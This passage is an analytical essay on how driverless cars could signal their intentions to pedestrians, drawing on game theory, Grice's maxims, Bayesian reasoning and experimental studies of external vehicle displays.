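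MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a 2024 lecture, describes two extremes. When sender and receiver have identical interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. When their interests are directly opposed, cheap talk is worth no more than babbling, in which messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. A crossing falls between these extremes. Pedestrians have good reason to believe a warning that a car cannot stop, since both sides want to avoid a crash, but less reason to believe a display of how reluctant it is to stop. This favours a lamp with two clear states over one that shows degrees of willingness to stop.

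### Messages that cost something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places models of communication on a continuum. At one end is cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, and at the other is verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A car's signal probably belongs a little way from the cheap-talk end, because a company whose car displayed "Stopping" and then hit somebody would face lawsuits, and its logs would show the message.

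A car that brakes without intending to stop loses time. The car in the earlier example approaches at 50 km/h and brakes at 2.4 m/s². If it brakes for two seconds and then speeds up again at 1.5 m/s², it loses just under a second. If it brakes for four seconds first, it loses about 3.6 seconds. A car that really is going to stop loses very little by braking early, because it has to wait for the pedestrian anyway. A selfish car has no obvious reason to fake early braking, because it would also give up going first, which is what it and the pedestrian both want.

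The car could also bluff by keeping going at full speed while planning to stop if the pedestrian steps out. But if it waits until it is 20 m from its stopping point, it has to brake at 4.8 m/s², which is harder than any of the rates in the passenger-comfort study. The bluff also leaves less room for error. A car can therefore make its intention to yield believable by braking early, and a lamp can add to that once the braking has begun. The car can still accelerate again, but the longer it has braked, the more it loses by doing so.

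### Selfish drivers who still communicate

The crossing game suggests that selfish road users can benefit from signals. Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024), in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, tested this idea by simulating lane changes between two vehicles. The driver in the main lane moves first and either makes room for the joining driver or blocks them. The joining driver then merges or waits. Each driver maximises only their own payoff, which combines comfort, following distance and speed, with a time penalty if the joining driver waits and a penalty of 250 for a crash.

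The joining driver does not know whether the main-lane driver is attentive or cooperative. In the model, 75% of main-lane drivers are attentive and 60% are cooperative. Punitive drivers tailgate anyone who merges uninvited. Signals help the joining driver work out which kind of driver this is. Attentive drivers make eye contact 90% of the time and distracted ones 5% of the time, and cooperative drivers make friendly gestures far more often than punitive ones. Before any signals, the chance that the main-lane driver is both attentive and cooperative is 45%. Under the model's probabilities, eye contact followed by a friendly gesture raises it to about 85%.

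Bitar and colleagues compared joining drivers who read no signals, those who read only the main-lane driver's acceleration, and those who also read that driver's eye contact and gestures. They ran each comparison twice, in a "transparent" and a "blind" version. In the transparent version, each driver knew the other's preferences and limits, such as comfortable braking and minimum following distance, but not the other's attention or intention. In the blind version, each driver assumed the other was like themselves. A mismatch means that either one driver made room and the other waited, or one blocked and the other merged anyway.

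| | No signals | Acceleration only | Acceleration and explicit signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches, transparent | 243 | 230 | 176 |
| Mismatches, blind | 358 | 346 | 322 |
| Near misses, transparent | 47 | 35 | 32 |
| Near misses, blind | 63 | 74 | 74 |
| Crashes, transparent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes, blind | 14 | 12 | 9 |

The paper gives 30,000 interactions per group, but it reports 74 near misses as 0.74%, which fits 10,000. In its headline result, mismatches fell by 28% in the transparent version and by about 10% in the blind one when the full set of signals was compared with none. Each figure is the average of the reductions in the two kinds of mismatch. Acceleration alone reduced the total number of mismatches by only 5% in the transparent version and 3% in the blind one, so most of the improvement came with the explicit signals. Both drivers' average payoffs also rose, but in the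 transparent version, adding explicit signals to acceleration made no statistically significant difference to payoffs.

These results support the claim that communication can be useful without a shared goal. They do not show that selfish drivers would choose to be honest, because Bitar and colleagues fixed in advance how often each kind of driver gives each signal. A punitive driver in the simulation cannot switch to making friendly gestures more often, even if they work. Crawford and Sobel asked what happens when the sender can choose signals for their effect.

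Several features of the simulation do not carry over to pedestrians. Both drivers receive the same penalty for a crash, and both can adjust their speed for many seconds as they travel in the same direction. The joining driver knows exactly how common distracted and punitive drivers are, whereas few pedestrians know how often a particular company's cars fail to notice people. In the blind version, crashes fell when the joining driver could read signals, but near misses rose by 17%. Bitar and colleagues attribute the rise to that driver taking more risks, which would be more dangerous for a pedestrian, who has no vehicle for protection.

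Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, start from the opposite assumption. They object that game-theoretic traffic models treat drivers as perfectly rational, leave out communication, and mostly reduce driving to a few discrete choices. In their model, safety is the drivers' joint primary objective. Each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other will go, and changes the plan only when the risk of a collision rises above a personal threshold. Drivers update their beliefs from each other's signals and movements. A driver can also slow down just to show that the other can go first.

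Siebinga and colleagues tried this on two simulated cars approaching a merge. When both cars started identically but one driver tolerated more risk, the cautious driver braked first and the other went ahead. In another run, a small change to the cautious driver's settings reversed the order. The model produced plausible behaviour, but they did not fit it to data from real drivers.

The two approaches are more similar than they appear. Siebinga and colleagues fairly criticise many traffic models for leaving out communication, but game theory can include it, as Crawford and Sobel's work shows. A large crash penalty also has much the same effect as a shared interest in safety. Neither assumption determines who goes first, and in Siebinga and colleagues' model whoever tolerates more risk generally has the advantage. Their criticism of the rationality assumption is stronger. *A merging interaction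 model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) cites research on vehicles and pedestrians in which short-term payoffs could not explain people's behaviour unless researchers also included implicit communication and people's reasoning about each other's minds. The two-by-two game therefore shows each side's incentives better than it predicts what people will do.

### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

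If the more cautious party goes second, a driverless car should usually end up yielding to pedestrians. Millard-Ball (2018) makes this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, using the game of chicken. Pedestrians today often wait even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, and its makers have programmed it to avoid hitting people. In the crossing game, this is like telling the pedestrian that q is 100%, so crossing always has a payoff of 2 and the pedestrian no longer needs a signal.

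Millard-Ball's blog summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds the condition that the car has enough distance to brake. A person who steps out 15 m in front of a car at 50 km/h forces it to brake at 6.4 m/s², even if it reacts instantly. At 8 m it would need to brake at about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Pedestrians who trust the car to stop but misjudge its distance could still be killed.

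Millard-Ball expects cautious cars to be slow in dense cities. The paper, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares the passenger's experience to driving through crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give more streets over to pedestrians. All this is a prediction from a model, and Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*.

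People have obstructed driverless cars. Around Chandler, Arizona, residents threw stones at Waymo's test vans and slashed their tyres, and police had recorded about twenty incidents by the end of 2018. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A woman riding in a Waymo there reported in 2024 that two men had stood in front of the car and asked for her phone number while it waited. The San Francisco incidents show that some people will take advantage of a car that won't push past them. But these people were protesting or harassing somebody, not trying to cross the road, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary pedestrians would do what Millard-Ball predicts.

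### Whether a car should hide what it is

One response is to stop people from recognising driverless cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* discusses Volvo's strategy of leaving its self-driving cars unmarked. It also includes Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians who cannot tell which cars are automated may wait until they are sure a car has seen them.

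The crossing game gives an idea of how long this could work. Suppose that driverless cars always stop for someone who steps out and that human drivers do so 90% of the time. Pedestrians who can't tell them apart will cross only if there is a 98% chance that the car will yield, which requires driverless cars to make up about 81% of traffic. If driverless cars are marked, pedestrians can step out in front of any of them from the first day. In practice the disguise would be imperfect, because many driverless cars carry conspicuous sensors and a pedestrian can put a foot in the road to see how a car reacts.

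A car could also hide its intention. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues, 2025) extended the lane-change simulation so that the joining driver could either indicate or force a merge without warning. Compared with having no signals, this choice improved the joining driver's average payoff by 21% in the transparent version and 43% in the blind one, and reduced near misses by 82% and 70% respectively. Compared with always indicating, it left the main-lane driver about 5% worse off in the transparent version but better off in the blind one.

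Much of concealment's apparent advantage comes from the rules of the simulation. A main-lane driver could punish a forced merge but could not block it, so the joining driver benefited from moving first. Even then, joining drivers chose to indicate in 38% of interactions, and those who tried to force a merge and had to abandon it did about 2.6 times worse than those who indicated and waited. At a crossing, the equivalent of a forced merge would be a car that drives at people without warning and relies on them to jump back. Bitar and colleagues distinguish between choosing what to communicate and actively misleading someone, and say that any use of deception by automated vehicles needs clear ethical limits and accountability.

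Hiding an intention to yield makes little sense, even for a car designed to serve only its passengers. Once the car has decided to stop, it can move off sooner if the pedestrian crosses promptly, and failing to signal prolongs the wait. A "Stopping" signal also does little to encourage pedestrians to take advantage of the car, because they do so knowing that it will stop for anyone, and they know this with or without the signal. Hiding an intention to keep going is worse, since it can lead someone to step into the car's path.

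Hiding the fact that the car is driverless is easier to defend. A pedestrian mainly needs to know whether the car will stop, and an unmarked car has not signalled anything false. Bitar and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate less with machines, so the company can argue that it is only asking for the courtesy people already show human drivers.

The argument against disguising the car is that the disguise works only because pedestrians are afraid. They wait for the unmarked car because a human driver might not stop, so the company benefits from the danger that other drivers create. The disguise also withholds information that pedestrians may need, since someone who mistakes the passenger for the driver may look for eye contact and misread a glance as permission to cross. A company worried about obstruction has other options, such as reporting harassment to the police, that do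 not leave every other pedestrian less informed. These reasons for openness seem to me to outweigh the risk of delay, though the company's case would be stronger in a city where pedestrians really did bring driverless cars to a halt.

### Rational but not friendly

Grice's principle can apply to parties who compete for the same stretch of road if, as the linguist Bethan Davies (2000) argues in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, it does not require people to be helpful. She says linguists have gradually read the everyday sense of "cooperation" into Grice's technical term. Grice said only that conversations are cooperative "to some degree at least", whereas rationality recurs throughout his philosophy.

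In her best example, a lecturer at an English department party asks a newly hired poet what sort of poetry he writes, and the poet replies aggressively, "Name me six poets." The reply is no help at all, but its meaning is clear. The lecturer assumes that it has a point and works out that the poet thinks the lecturer knows nothing about poetry and that the question is therefore not worth answering. For this inference to work, the poet has to want to be understood, but he does not have to be nice.

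This reading explains much of what happens on roads. A driver who sounds the horn and speeds up is not being friendly, but the pedestrian understands that the car will not stop. Both benefit from that understanding, just as both sides of the crossing game benefit from a believable message about who will go first. A car that is about to yield, or one that cannot stop in time, itself benefits from sending a clear, relevant and truthful signal.

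The reading does not help with a car that displays "Not stopping" but would stop if it had to. The message is clear and relevant, and a rational company might well choose it if pedestrians believed it. The lecturer can understand the poet's insult without trusting him, but the pedestrian has to decide whether the sign is true. Rationality explains how people interpret signals between competitors, but it supports honesty only when the sender benefits from the receiver knowing the truth. Where the sender would gain from a bluff, the maxim of quality needs other support, such as a penalty for lying or a rule against it.

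One possible source of such a rule, which Davies discusses, is the philosopher Richard Grandy's suggestion that Grice's rational speakers would follow the cooperative principle on moral grounds, as Kant's ethics would require, and not because it was useful. Davies is wary of making morality Grice's sole motive, and notes that his account relies on introspection and ignores relations between people. But the suggestion suits driverless cars unusually well. A human driver can decide at each crossing whether to bluff, while a company has to write its policy in advance and can forbid false signals everywhere, even where they would save time. Pedestrians would have reason to rely on that policy if regulators could check the software and the logs.

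## Deciding whether to signal, and what silence then means

A company that forbids false signals still has to decide how often its cars should send true ones. The naive prediction from the maxim of quantity was based only on what the car's motion leaves out. Pedestrians also learn from context, such as a zebra crossing, a queue ahead of the car, or knowledge of how local drivers behave. With context included, the maxim implies that a car should signal explicitly only where motion and context together leave the pedestrian in doubt.

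This has two testable consequences. People who already share the road should rarely signal to each other unless their movements are ambiguous, and a signal on a car should change pedestrians' behaviour most when the car's motion is hardest to read.

### How often road users signal today

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched people cross at six places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer followed a pedestrian while another watched the approaching driver. Of the 989 observations, 701 were interactions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time. Pedestrians had priority only at the zebra crossing.

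| Site | Interactions | Drivers who slowed for the pedestrian | Drivers who gestured | Pedestrians who gestured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | 59 | 3 of 138 | 8 of 199 |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | 36 | 5 of 168 | 9 of 211 |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | 23 | 5 of 50 | 4 of 107 |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 10 | 3 of 53 | 9 of 87 |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | 25 | 0 | no data | 0 of 25 |
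| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 52 | 3 of 66 | 8 of 71 |

No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 5% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle. In a survey of 144 people who had just crossed, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

These figures understate how often drivers signal when they have something to announce. Drivers slowed for the pedestrian in only 180 of the 701 interactions, and in most of the others the driver had priority and drove on. Lee and colleagues do not report which gestures went with giving way, but even if all of them did, drivers gestured in only about 15% of the cases where they yielded.

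The figures do not show that people signal more where priority is unclear. Drivers gestured slightly more often at the zebra crossing than in Leeds or Athens, and the highest rate, at the Munich intersection, comes from five people. Some of the pedestrians' gestures may have been thanks, as they were in Boston. The sites were also poor places to look for encounters with unclear priority, because nearly all the roads had a 50 km/h limit. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication on slower roads, at close range and in deadlocks. They dropped eye contact from their checklist after a pilot because observers could not be certain when it had happened.

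Drivers may also signal rarely because they have little to signal with. They can show which way they will turn, but *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) points out that they have few ways to show whether they will slow down or keep their speed. A wave is hard to see through a windscreen at 40 m. The Leeds, Athens and Munich observations are therefore good evidence that pedestrians can usually manage with motion cues, but much weaker evidence that they would gain nothing from a better signal.

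A study of motorway driving gives an idea of how much drivers learn from context. Lee and Domeyer describe research by Felbel and colleagues (2025), in which drivers in Germany kept a verbal diary about lane changes. Context, such as the spacing between vehicles, accounted for 45% of the communication they described, movement along or across the lane for 42%, and explicit cues, such as indicators, for 13%. That last share is low, given that indicators are standard equipment designed for this manoeuvre. But the figures are shares of what drivers mentioned and do not measure how much each cue helped. One flash of an indicator may make clear what several observations about spacing did not. The results may also not apply to pedestrians, who have less time and much less protection than motorway drivers.

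Designers can learn from Felbel and colleagues that a car will signal too often if its software bases the decision only on the car's own motion. A car pulling up at a red light does not need to tell a pedestrian that it is stopping, even if its braking is too gentle to notice.

### Whether cars need new signals at all

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour. The main argument against them is that pedestrians already cross without looking at the driver, so a driverless car does not need an interface to replace the driver. In research by Moore and colleagues (2019), pedestrians usually crossed without noticing an automated car's features and hardly changed how they walked, even when the driver's seat was empty. Darkness, glare and sunglasses also often hide a driver's eyes.

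Another objection is that researchers have produced dozens of designs without agreeing on colours, on text, or on whether a car should give instructions. Nearly all of these designs have been tested with one car and one pedestrian. The remaining objection is that pedestrians may miss a signal, as they often did when Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tried out a light strip on a busy city street. Interfaces can also confuse people or lead them to rely too much on a signal.

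The best evidence on the other side comes from a virtual-reality experiment on timing by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), in which 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car was going to stop, it always began braking 35 m away, but its display changed to "yielding" at 50 m, 35 m or 20 m. People felt safe earlier with every display than without one, and the effect was largest when the display changed at 50 m, before the car began braking. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance" because software can announce its plan before acting on it, whereas a driver's plans are private and fuzzy.

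They also argue that motion cues can mislead. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 intersection crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. A clear signal might have prevented some of these crashes, but it would not help where the driver, or the software, had failed to notice anybody.

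Their argument from eye contact has limits. Onkhar and colleagues (2022) varied when a driver looked at the viewer and whether the car yielded. Eye contact made no difference when the car was far away, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off. It had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting. This is what the maxim of quantity would predict, because a car's motion is most ambiguous at these moments.

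The argument from preference seems to me the weakest. Of De Clercq's 28 participants, 23 ranked having no display last. When Forke and colleagues (2021) asked people who had met an automated shuttle in real traffic, 17 called its external signals necessary, 8 helpful but not necessary and 5 unnecessary. But most of Cefkin's participants liked the idea of a light strip that they had just failed to notice. Saying yes to more information costs nothing in an interview, so it shows little about whether the information is needed. (The fifth argument, that interfaces can also show such things as whether the car has detected somebody, concerns what to say and not whether to speak.)

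Lee and Domeyer, who reviewed a decade of this research, side with neither camp. They think researchers have too readily assumed that an extra cue reduces ambiguity, and that the need for interfaces will be unclear until there are good measures for judging them. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization, from 2018 and 2025, also take no position on whether a car should have signals, but recommend that any signals match the vehicle's motion and that there be at most three messages. Eisele's 2025 dissertation, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, concludes from five experiments that interfaces can change when people cross, but that they complement speed and distance, which remain crucial cues.

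Much of this dispute comes from measuring different things. The case against interfaces relies on how seldom people signal across all encounters, while the case for them relies on how much a signal helps in a few awkward seconds. Both findings can be true, and the maxim of quantity predicts both. If signals are rarely needed, a lamp should stay dark in most encounters, but that is a poor reason to build the car without one, just as it would be a poor reason to remove horns because drivers seldom use them.

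### Making the car's motion harder to read

If the maxim is right, the same signal should help more when braking is ambiguous. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, tested this with 23 people in their twenties at Hunan University. Participants watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h and stopping where they were supposedly standing. They swiped up or down on a tablet as they became more or less willing to cross. The car braked mildly, aggressively, or in a mixed style that began mildly and then kept a fairly high speed until a hard stop. In half the clips, a green sign on the grille lit up with the Chinese for "Please cross".

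The sign made participants more willing to cross with all three braking styles and reduced the differences between the styles. Its effect was greatest with mixed braking, slightly smaller with aggressive braking, and smallest with mild braking. In interviews, participants said that the mixed style first suggested that the car was yielding and then made them doubt it. The result fits the maxim well. However, the car stopped in every clip, so the sign was always true, and the experiment cannot show whether people would have believed a false one as readily.

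Participants were also more willing to cross if the sign was lit at the moment the car stopped and a second later, although a naive reading of the maxim of quantity would make a signal that the car will stop redundant by then. Tian, Luo and Tan suggest that after a hard stop people need time to confirm that the car is ready for them to cross. The remaining doubt is about whether the car will stay stopped. Quantity is therefore a reason to keep the lamp on after the car has stopped, until the pedestrian is clear.

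Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, used a real vehicle and let people cross in front of it. On a test track in Braunschweig, 43 people stood at the roadside while a van with blacked-out windows approached at 30 km/h. The experimenters said that the van was automated, but a hidden driver was at the wheel (a Wizard-of-Oz study). The van braked either gently from 27.5 m (1.73 m/s²) or harder from 20 m (2.77 m/s²), and stopped 7.5 m away. A cyan light band under the windscreen was off, steadily lit to show that the van was driving itself, or steadily lit until 27.5 m and then pulsing to show that it would yield. Participants learned these meanings beforehand and were asked to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. In two extra trials, the van drove past with the band off.

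Lau and colleagues timed people from the moment the van began to brake, so the clock started later when it braked late. At 30 km/h the van takes 0.9 s to get from 27.5 m to 20 m. Adding this to the late-braking times puts every condition on the same clock. (The steady-light figures below follow from the averages in the paper.)

| Light band | Start of crossing, gentle early braking | Start of crossing, harder late braking | Pleasantness out of 9, early | Pleasantness out of 9, late |
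|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.1 s | 2.8 s | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Steady | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Pulsing | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 7.7 | 7.1 |

People set off about two seconds after the light began pulsing, however the van braked, so they apparently responded more to the light than to the braking. In the late-braking condition, seven of the 43 started to cross before the van began to slow. This was harmless here because the signal was always accurate.

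The maxim predicts that the pulsing should save more time with gentle braking, which is harder to see. It saved 1.1 s with gentle braking and 0.9 s with harder braking, as predicted, but Lau and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between light and braking. Perhaps neither manoeuvre was ambiguous enough to produce a clear difference. Or people who know exactly what a light means may stop studying the car's motion, in which case the benefit of a signal would depend less on the motion than the maxim suggests.

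Outside this experiment, the evidence on how soon people cross is mixed. Lau and colleagues cite two studies in which people set off or decided earlier when a light showed that the car would yield, and two others that found no reliable difference. In one of these last two, instructions about the signals made people cross sooner. These experiments therefore partly measure whether participants have learned the convention.

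### When people expect a signal

The steady light in Braunschweig was accurate and never changed, but participants rated the van's behaviour as less safe with it than with no light at all (4.4 against 4.9 out of 7) and found the encounter less pleasant. Lau and colleagues' explanation is that people had learned to watch for pulsing and, because the steady light looked the same as the first stage of the pulsing one, waited for a change that did not come.

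This looks like the inference from "Mary has 4 cats". The van had a signal for yielding and was not using it, so people apparently concluded that it was not going to yield. They had less reason to conclude this when the band was off, because the van had also stopped for them in practice with the band off. The pleasantness scores support this reading. The steady light lowered them most when the van braked gently, which gave people little evidence to set against the missing signal. It hardly lowered them when the van braked harder and people could see for themselves that it was stopping.

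Silence can also be useful. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2025), a laboratory study from TU Dresden, had participants watch videos of an approaching automated car and indicate when they would start to cross. For some, a lit signal meant "I am braking", and for others it meant "I intend to yield to you". With either meaning, a lit signal showed people that the car was yielding, and an unlit one drew attention to its failure to yield. Trust in the car dropped sharply after it failed to yield. Participants soon went back to crossing as before, but their trust took longer to recover.

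A pedestrian can draw a more reliable inference from an unlit braking light than from an unlit intention light. A braking light can be wired to the brakes, so when it is off the car is very probably not braking. This is close to what Grice called natural meaning, as when spots mean measles. To infer from an unlit intention light that the car will not yield, a pedestrian must assume that its designers made it signal every time it yields. A lit braking light can still mislead, because cars brake for many reasons, and participants repeatedly mistook braking for an intention to yield.

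If silence already conveys "not yielding", a separate signal for that message may be unnecessary. In *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2022), 25 people watched videos of cars that either signalled that they would not yield or left people to infer it. Participants made better crossing decisions with either version than with no interface. In ambiguous situations there was no significant difference between the two versions, although participants tended to prefer the explicit one. With only 25 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

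Children also seem to learn to wait for a signal that hasn't appeared yet. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024), children who saw the signal come on late tended to hold back until it did. Without any signal, children relied too heavily on gradual slowing as a sign that the car would yield.

### How much a dark lamp should change a pedestrian's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, measures these effects. It is simplest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The pedestrian starts with some odds that the car will yield, then multiplies them by how often the evidence appears when the car yields, divided by how often it appears when the car does not.

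The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the lamp, a pedestrian thinks there is a 60% chance that the car will yield, so the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose also that cars show the signal 95% of the time when they yield and, by mistake, 2% of the time when they don't.

- If the lamp is lit, the odds become 1.5 × 0.95/0.02, or about 71, which is a probability of 99%.
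- If the lamp is dark, the odds become 1.5 × 0.05/0.98, or about 0.077, which is a probability of 7%.

An unlit lamp changes the pedestrian's belief more than a lit one does. If no car on the street had such a lamp, that belief would have stayed at 60%. Adding the signal therefore gives every car a second message, which it sends whenever the lamp is off, including in the 5% of yields when the lamp should have come on but did not.

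A pedestrian misled by a car's silence can correct the mistake by watching the car, but this takes strong evidence. Suppose gentle slowing is three times as common among cars that will yield as among cars that won't. On the street where cars have no lamps, seeing it raises the pedestrian's belief that the car will yield from 60% to 82%. If the car has a lamp and the lamp is dark, the same slowing raises that belief only from 7% to 19%. To get back to 60%, the pedestrian would need to see braking about 20 times as common among cars that yield. These dark-lamp figures assume that a lamp is equally likely to have failed however the car brakes. People in Braunschweig who saw a steady light and gentle braking were in a similar position.

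This creates a problem for the second half of the maxim of quantity, "no more than is required", which suggests leaving the lamp off when the braking is obvious. Suppose that 60% of yields are obvious and the lamp stays off in all of them. The lamp is then off in 62% of all yields, and an unlit lamp, taken alone, leaves the pedestrian's belief that the car will yield at 49%. Someone who knows the rule can do better by ignoring the unlit lamp when the braking is obvious and taking it to mean that the car won't yield when the braking isn't obvious. But this requires that the stops the car is programmed to treat as obvious are also obvious to the pedestrian. A person who has poor eyesight or has only just looked up may not find the braking obvious, and may take the unlit lamp to mean that the car isn't going to stop.

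It seems better for a car to signal every time it yields to somebody who is waiting, even when most people could tell from the braking. The redundant signals take up some attention on busy streets, but they keep the meaning of silence stable. Context is a safer reason than obvious braking to leave the lamp off. When the car is stopping at a red light, for example, the light is visible to both the car and the pedestrian, so the pedestrian does not have to guess what the designers considered obvious.

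### Streets where only some cars can signal

The calculation so far assumes that every car has the lamp, but for many years most will not. If half the cars lack it and look the same as the rest, cars show the signal in 47.5% of yields and 1% of non-yields. When the pedestrian sees a lit lamp, their belief that the car will yield still rises to 99%, but when they see none, it now falls only to 44%.

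| Share of cars with the lamp | Chance that a car will yield if no lamp is lit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 10% | 58% |
| None | 60% |

If even a small share of cars lack the lamp, pedestrians have much less reason to infer that a car showing no light won't yield. When 10% of cars lack the lamp, a car showing no light is two and a half times as likely to yield as when all cars have it.

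The 44% is also an average of two different groups. A car with an unlit lamp yields 7% of the time, and a car with no lamp yields 60%. A pedestrian who cannot tell them apart will overestimate the chance that the first will yield and underestimate the chance that the second will. People are not good at telling them apart. In a Wizard-of-Oz study that Lee and Domeyer summarise, only 18.7% of pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified the vehicle as automated. In another, 30% of cyclists noticed that there was no driver, although 98% did after the experimenters prompted them.

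Experiments confirm that signals on some cars affect how people treat the others. *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023), from TU Dresden, used videos of traffic in which some cars had a front brake light, and varied the share of equipped cars between groups of participants. The share changed how willing people were to cross in front of cars without the light, whether or not those cars yielded. The calculation above predicts that willingness falls as the light becomes more common, but in the experiment it rose or fell depending on the car's distance. A simple version of Bayes' rule can explain a weaker effect at long range, where even an equipped car may not have begun to brake, but not a reversal.

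*The Prevalence of Automated Vehicles (with eHMIs) May Influence Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* used a more realistic mix of traffic, in which only the automated cars had interfaces, and varied the proportion of automated cars. Eisele's dissertation reports that exposure to interfaces can change how people behave towards conventional cars. The extent depends on how common the interfaces are, and individuals adapt very differently. One company's choice of interface can therefore affect how pedestrians behave around another company's cars.

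When only some cars have displays, what pedestrians infer from the lack of a signal also depends on which messages the displays show. *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* studied displays that rate the risk of crossing as low, medium or high according to how soon the car will arrive. It compared versions that showed all three levels with versions that showed only one or two, in lines of vehicles where all or only some had the display. If displays light up only when the risk is low, pedestrians are cautious around any car without a lit display, including one that has no display at all. But if they light up only when the risk is high, the lack of a signal is reassuring, and a car with no display looks safe even when it is about to reach the pedestrian.

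Suppose the earlier figures are reversed, so that cars show a "not stopping" warning in 95% of non-yields and 2% of yields. A pedestrian who assumes that every car has a warning lamp will infer that a car showing no warning has a 97% chance of yielding. If the car has no lamp, the true chance is still 60%. With a yield signal, the same mistake would lead the pedestrian to estimate a 7% chance of yielding and wait unnecessarily at the kerb. A signal for yielding is therefore much safer than a signal for not yielding while equipped and unequipped cars share the road, even if the two convey the same information when every car has them.

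Marking the equipped cars would help pedestrians interpret a dark lamp. A pedestrian who saw the mark could apply the 7%, and one who saw no mark could stay at 60%. The turquoise marker lamps on Mercedes cars cannot do this because they are not paired with any signal for yielding, so seeing turquoise alone gives a pedestrian no information about whether the car will stop.

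## Choosing what to say: status, detection, intention or advice

Most of the signals that designers have proposed for driverless cars are of four kinds. A status signal shows that the car is driving itself, a detection signal shows that it has noticed a particular person, an intention signal shows what it will do next, and advice tells the pedestrian what to do. Taken at face value, Grice's maxim of relation favours intention, because a pedestrian at a kerb mainly needs to know whether the car will stop. But in surveys, advice persuades people most, and lawmakers are mostly writing rules for status signals.

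### What each message lets a pedestrian infer

| Message | Example | What a pedestrian can infer | What the software has to get right | Maxim under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A steady turquoise lamp | Nobody in the car has to be watching the road | Whether the driving system is on | Relation |
| Detection | A light that follows the pedestrian | The car has registered them, and so may stop | Where the person is | Quantity |
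| Intention | "Stopping" | The car will stop | The car's plan, and whether it can carry it out | Quality |
| Advice | "Walk" | The car will wait, and it is safe to cross | The car's plan and everybody else's | Quality, more severely |

A status signal is the easiest kind to keep true. If engineers wire the lamp to the driving system, it comes on whenever the system does, and a pedestrian can treat it as evidence that the car is driving itself, almost as spots are evidence of measles. Its weakness is relevance, since a car that is driving itself may be about to stop or drive past.

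Status can still matter to a pedestrian in two ways. First, some automated cars have a person behind the wheel who does not have to watch the road. That person may look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else, and a pedestrian who understands the turquoise lamp will not take the glance as permission to cross. Second, a pedestrian who believes that driverless cars always stop will treat the lamp as a reason to step out, which is why some companies would rather leave their cars unmarked.

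Pedestrians can infer more from a detection signal than it literally means. Suppose a light on the car turns to follow a pedestrian. The pedestrian can reason that the designers would show this only if it affected what a pedestrian should do, and that it does so only if the car will slow down for someone it has detected. By Grice's reasoning, "I have seen you" then conveys "I will stop for you". But the car may have priority and be about to drive on. People already make the mistake of assuming that a human driver who has seen them will stop, as the crash analysis by Habibovic and Davidsson showed. To block the inference, the car would need a second signal meaning "I have seen you and am not stopping".

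The literal content of a detection signal is also less informative when the software is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software detects 98% of the people waiting at kerbs, and that the car yields to 60% of those it detects and to none of the others. A pedestrian who knew this would give the car a 59% chance of yielding before seeing any signal. A lit detection signal would raise that only to 60%, while an unlit one would lower it to zero. The signal is therefore useful mainly as a warning when it stays off. An advantage of this warning is that nobody has to notice the software's error, because the light stays off whenever the software misses a pedestrian.

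An intention signal answers the pedestrian's question directly, but it is a prediction. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, separate messages about a car's current state, such as "Braking", from those about its target state, such as "Stopping". "Stopping" can turn out false if the plan changes, so it makes the maxim of quality harder to satisfy than "Braking", which is true as soon as the brakes are on.

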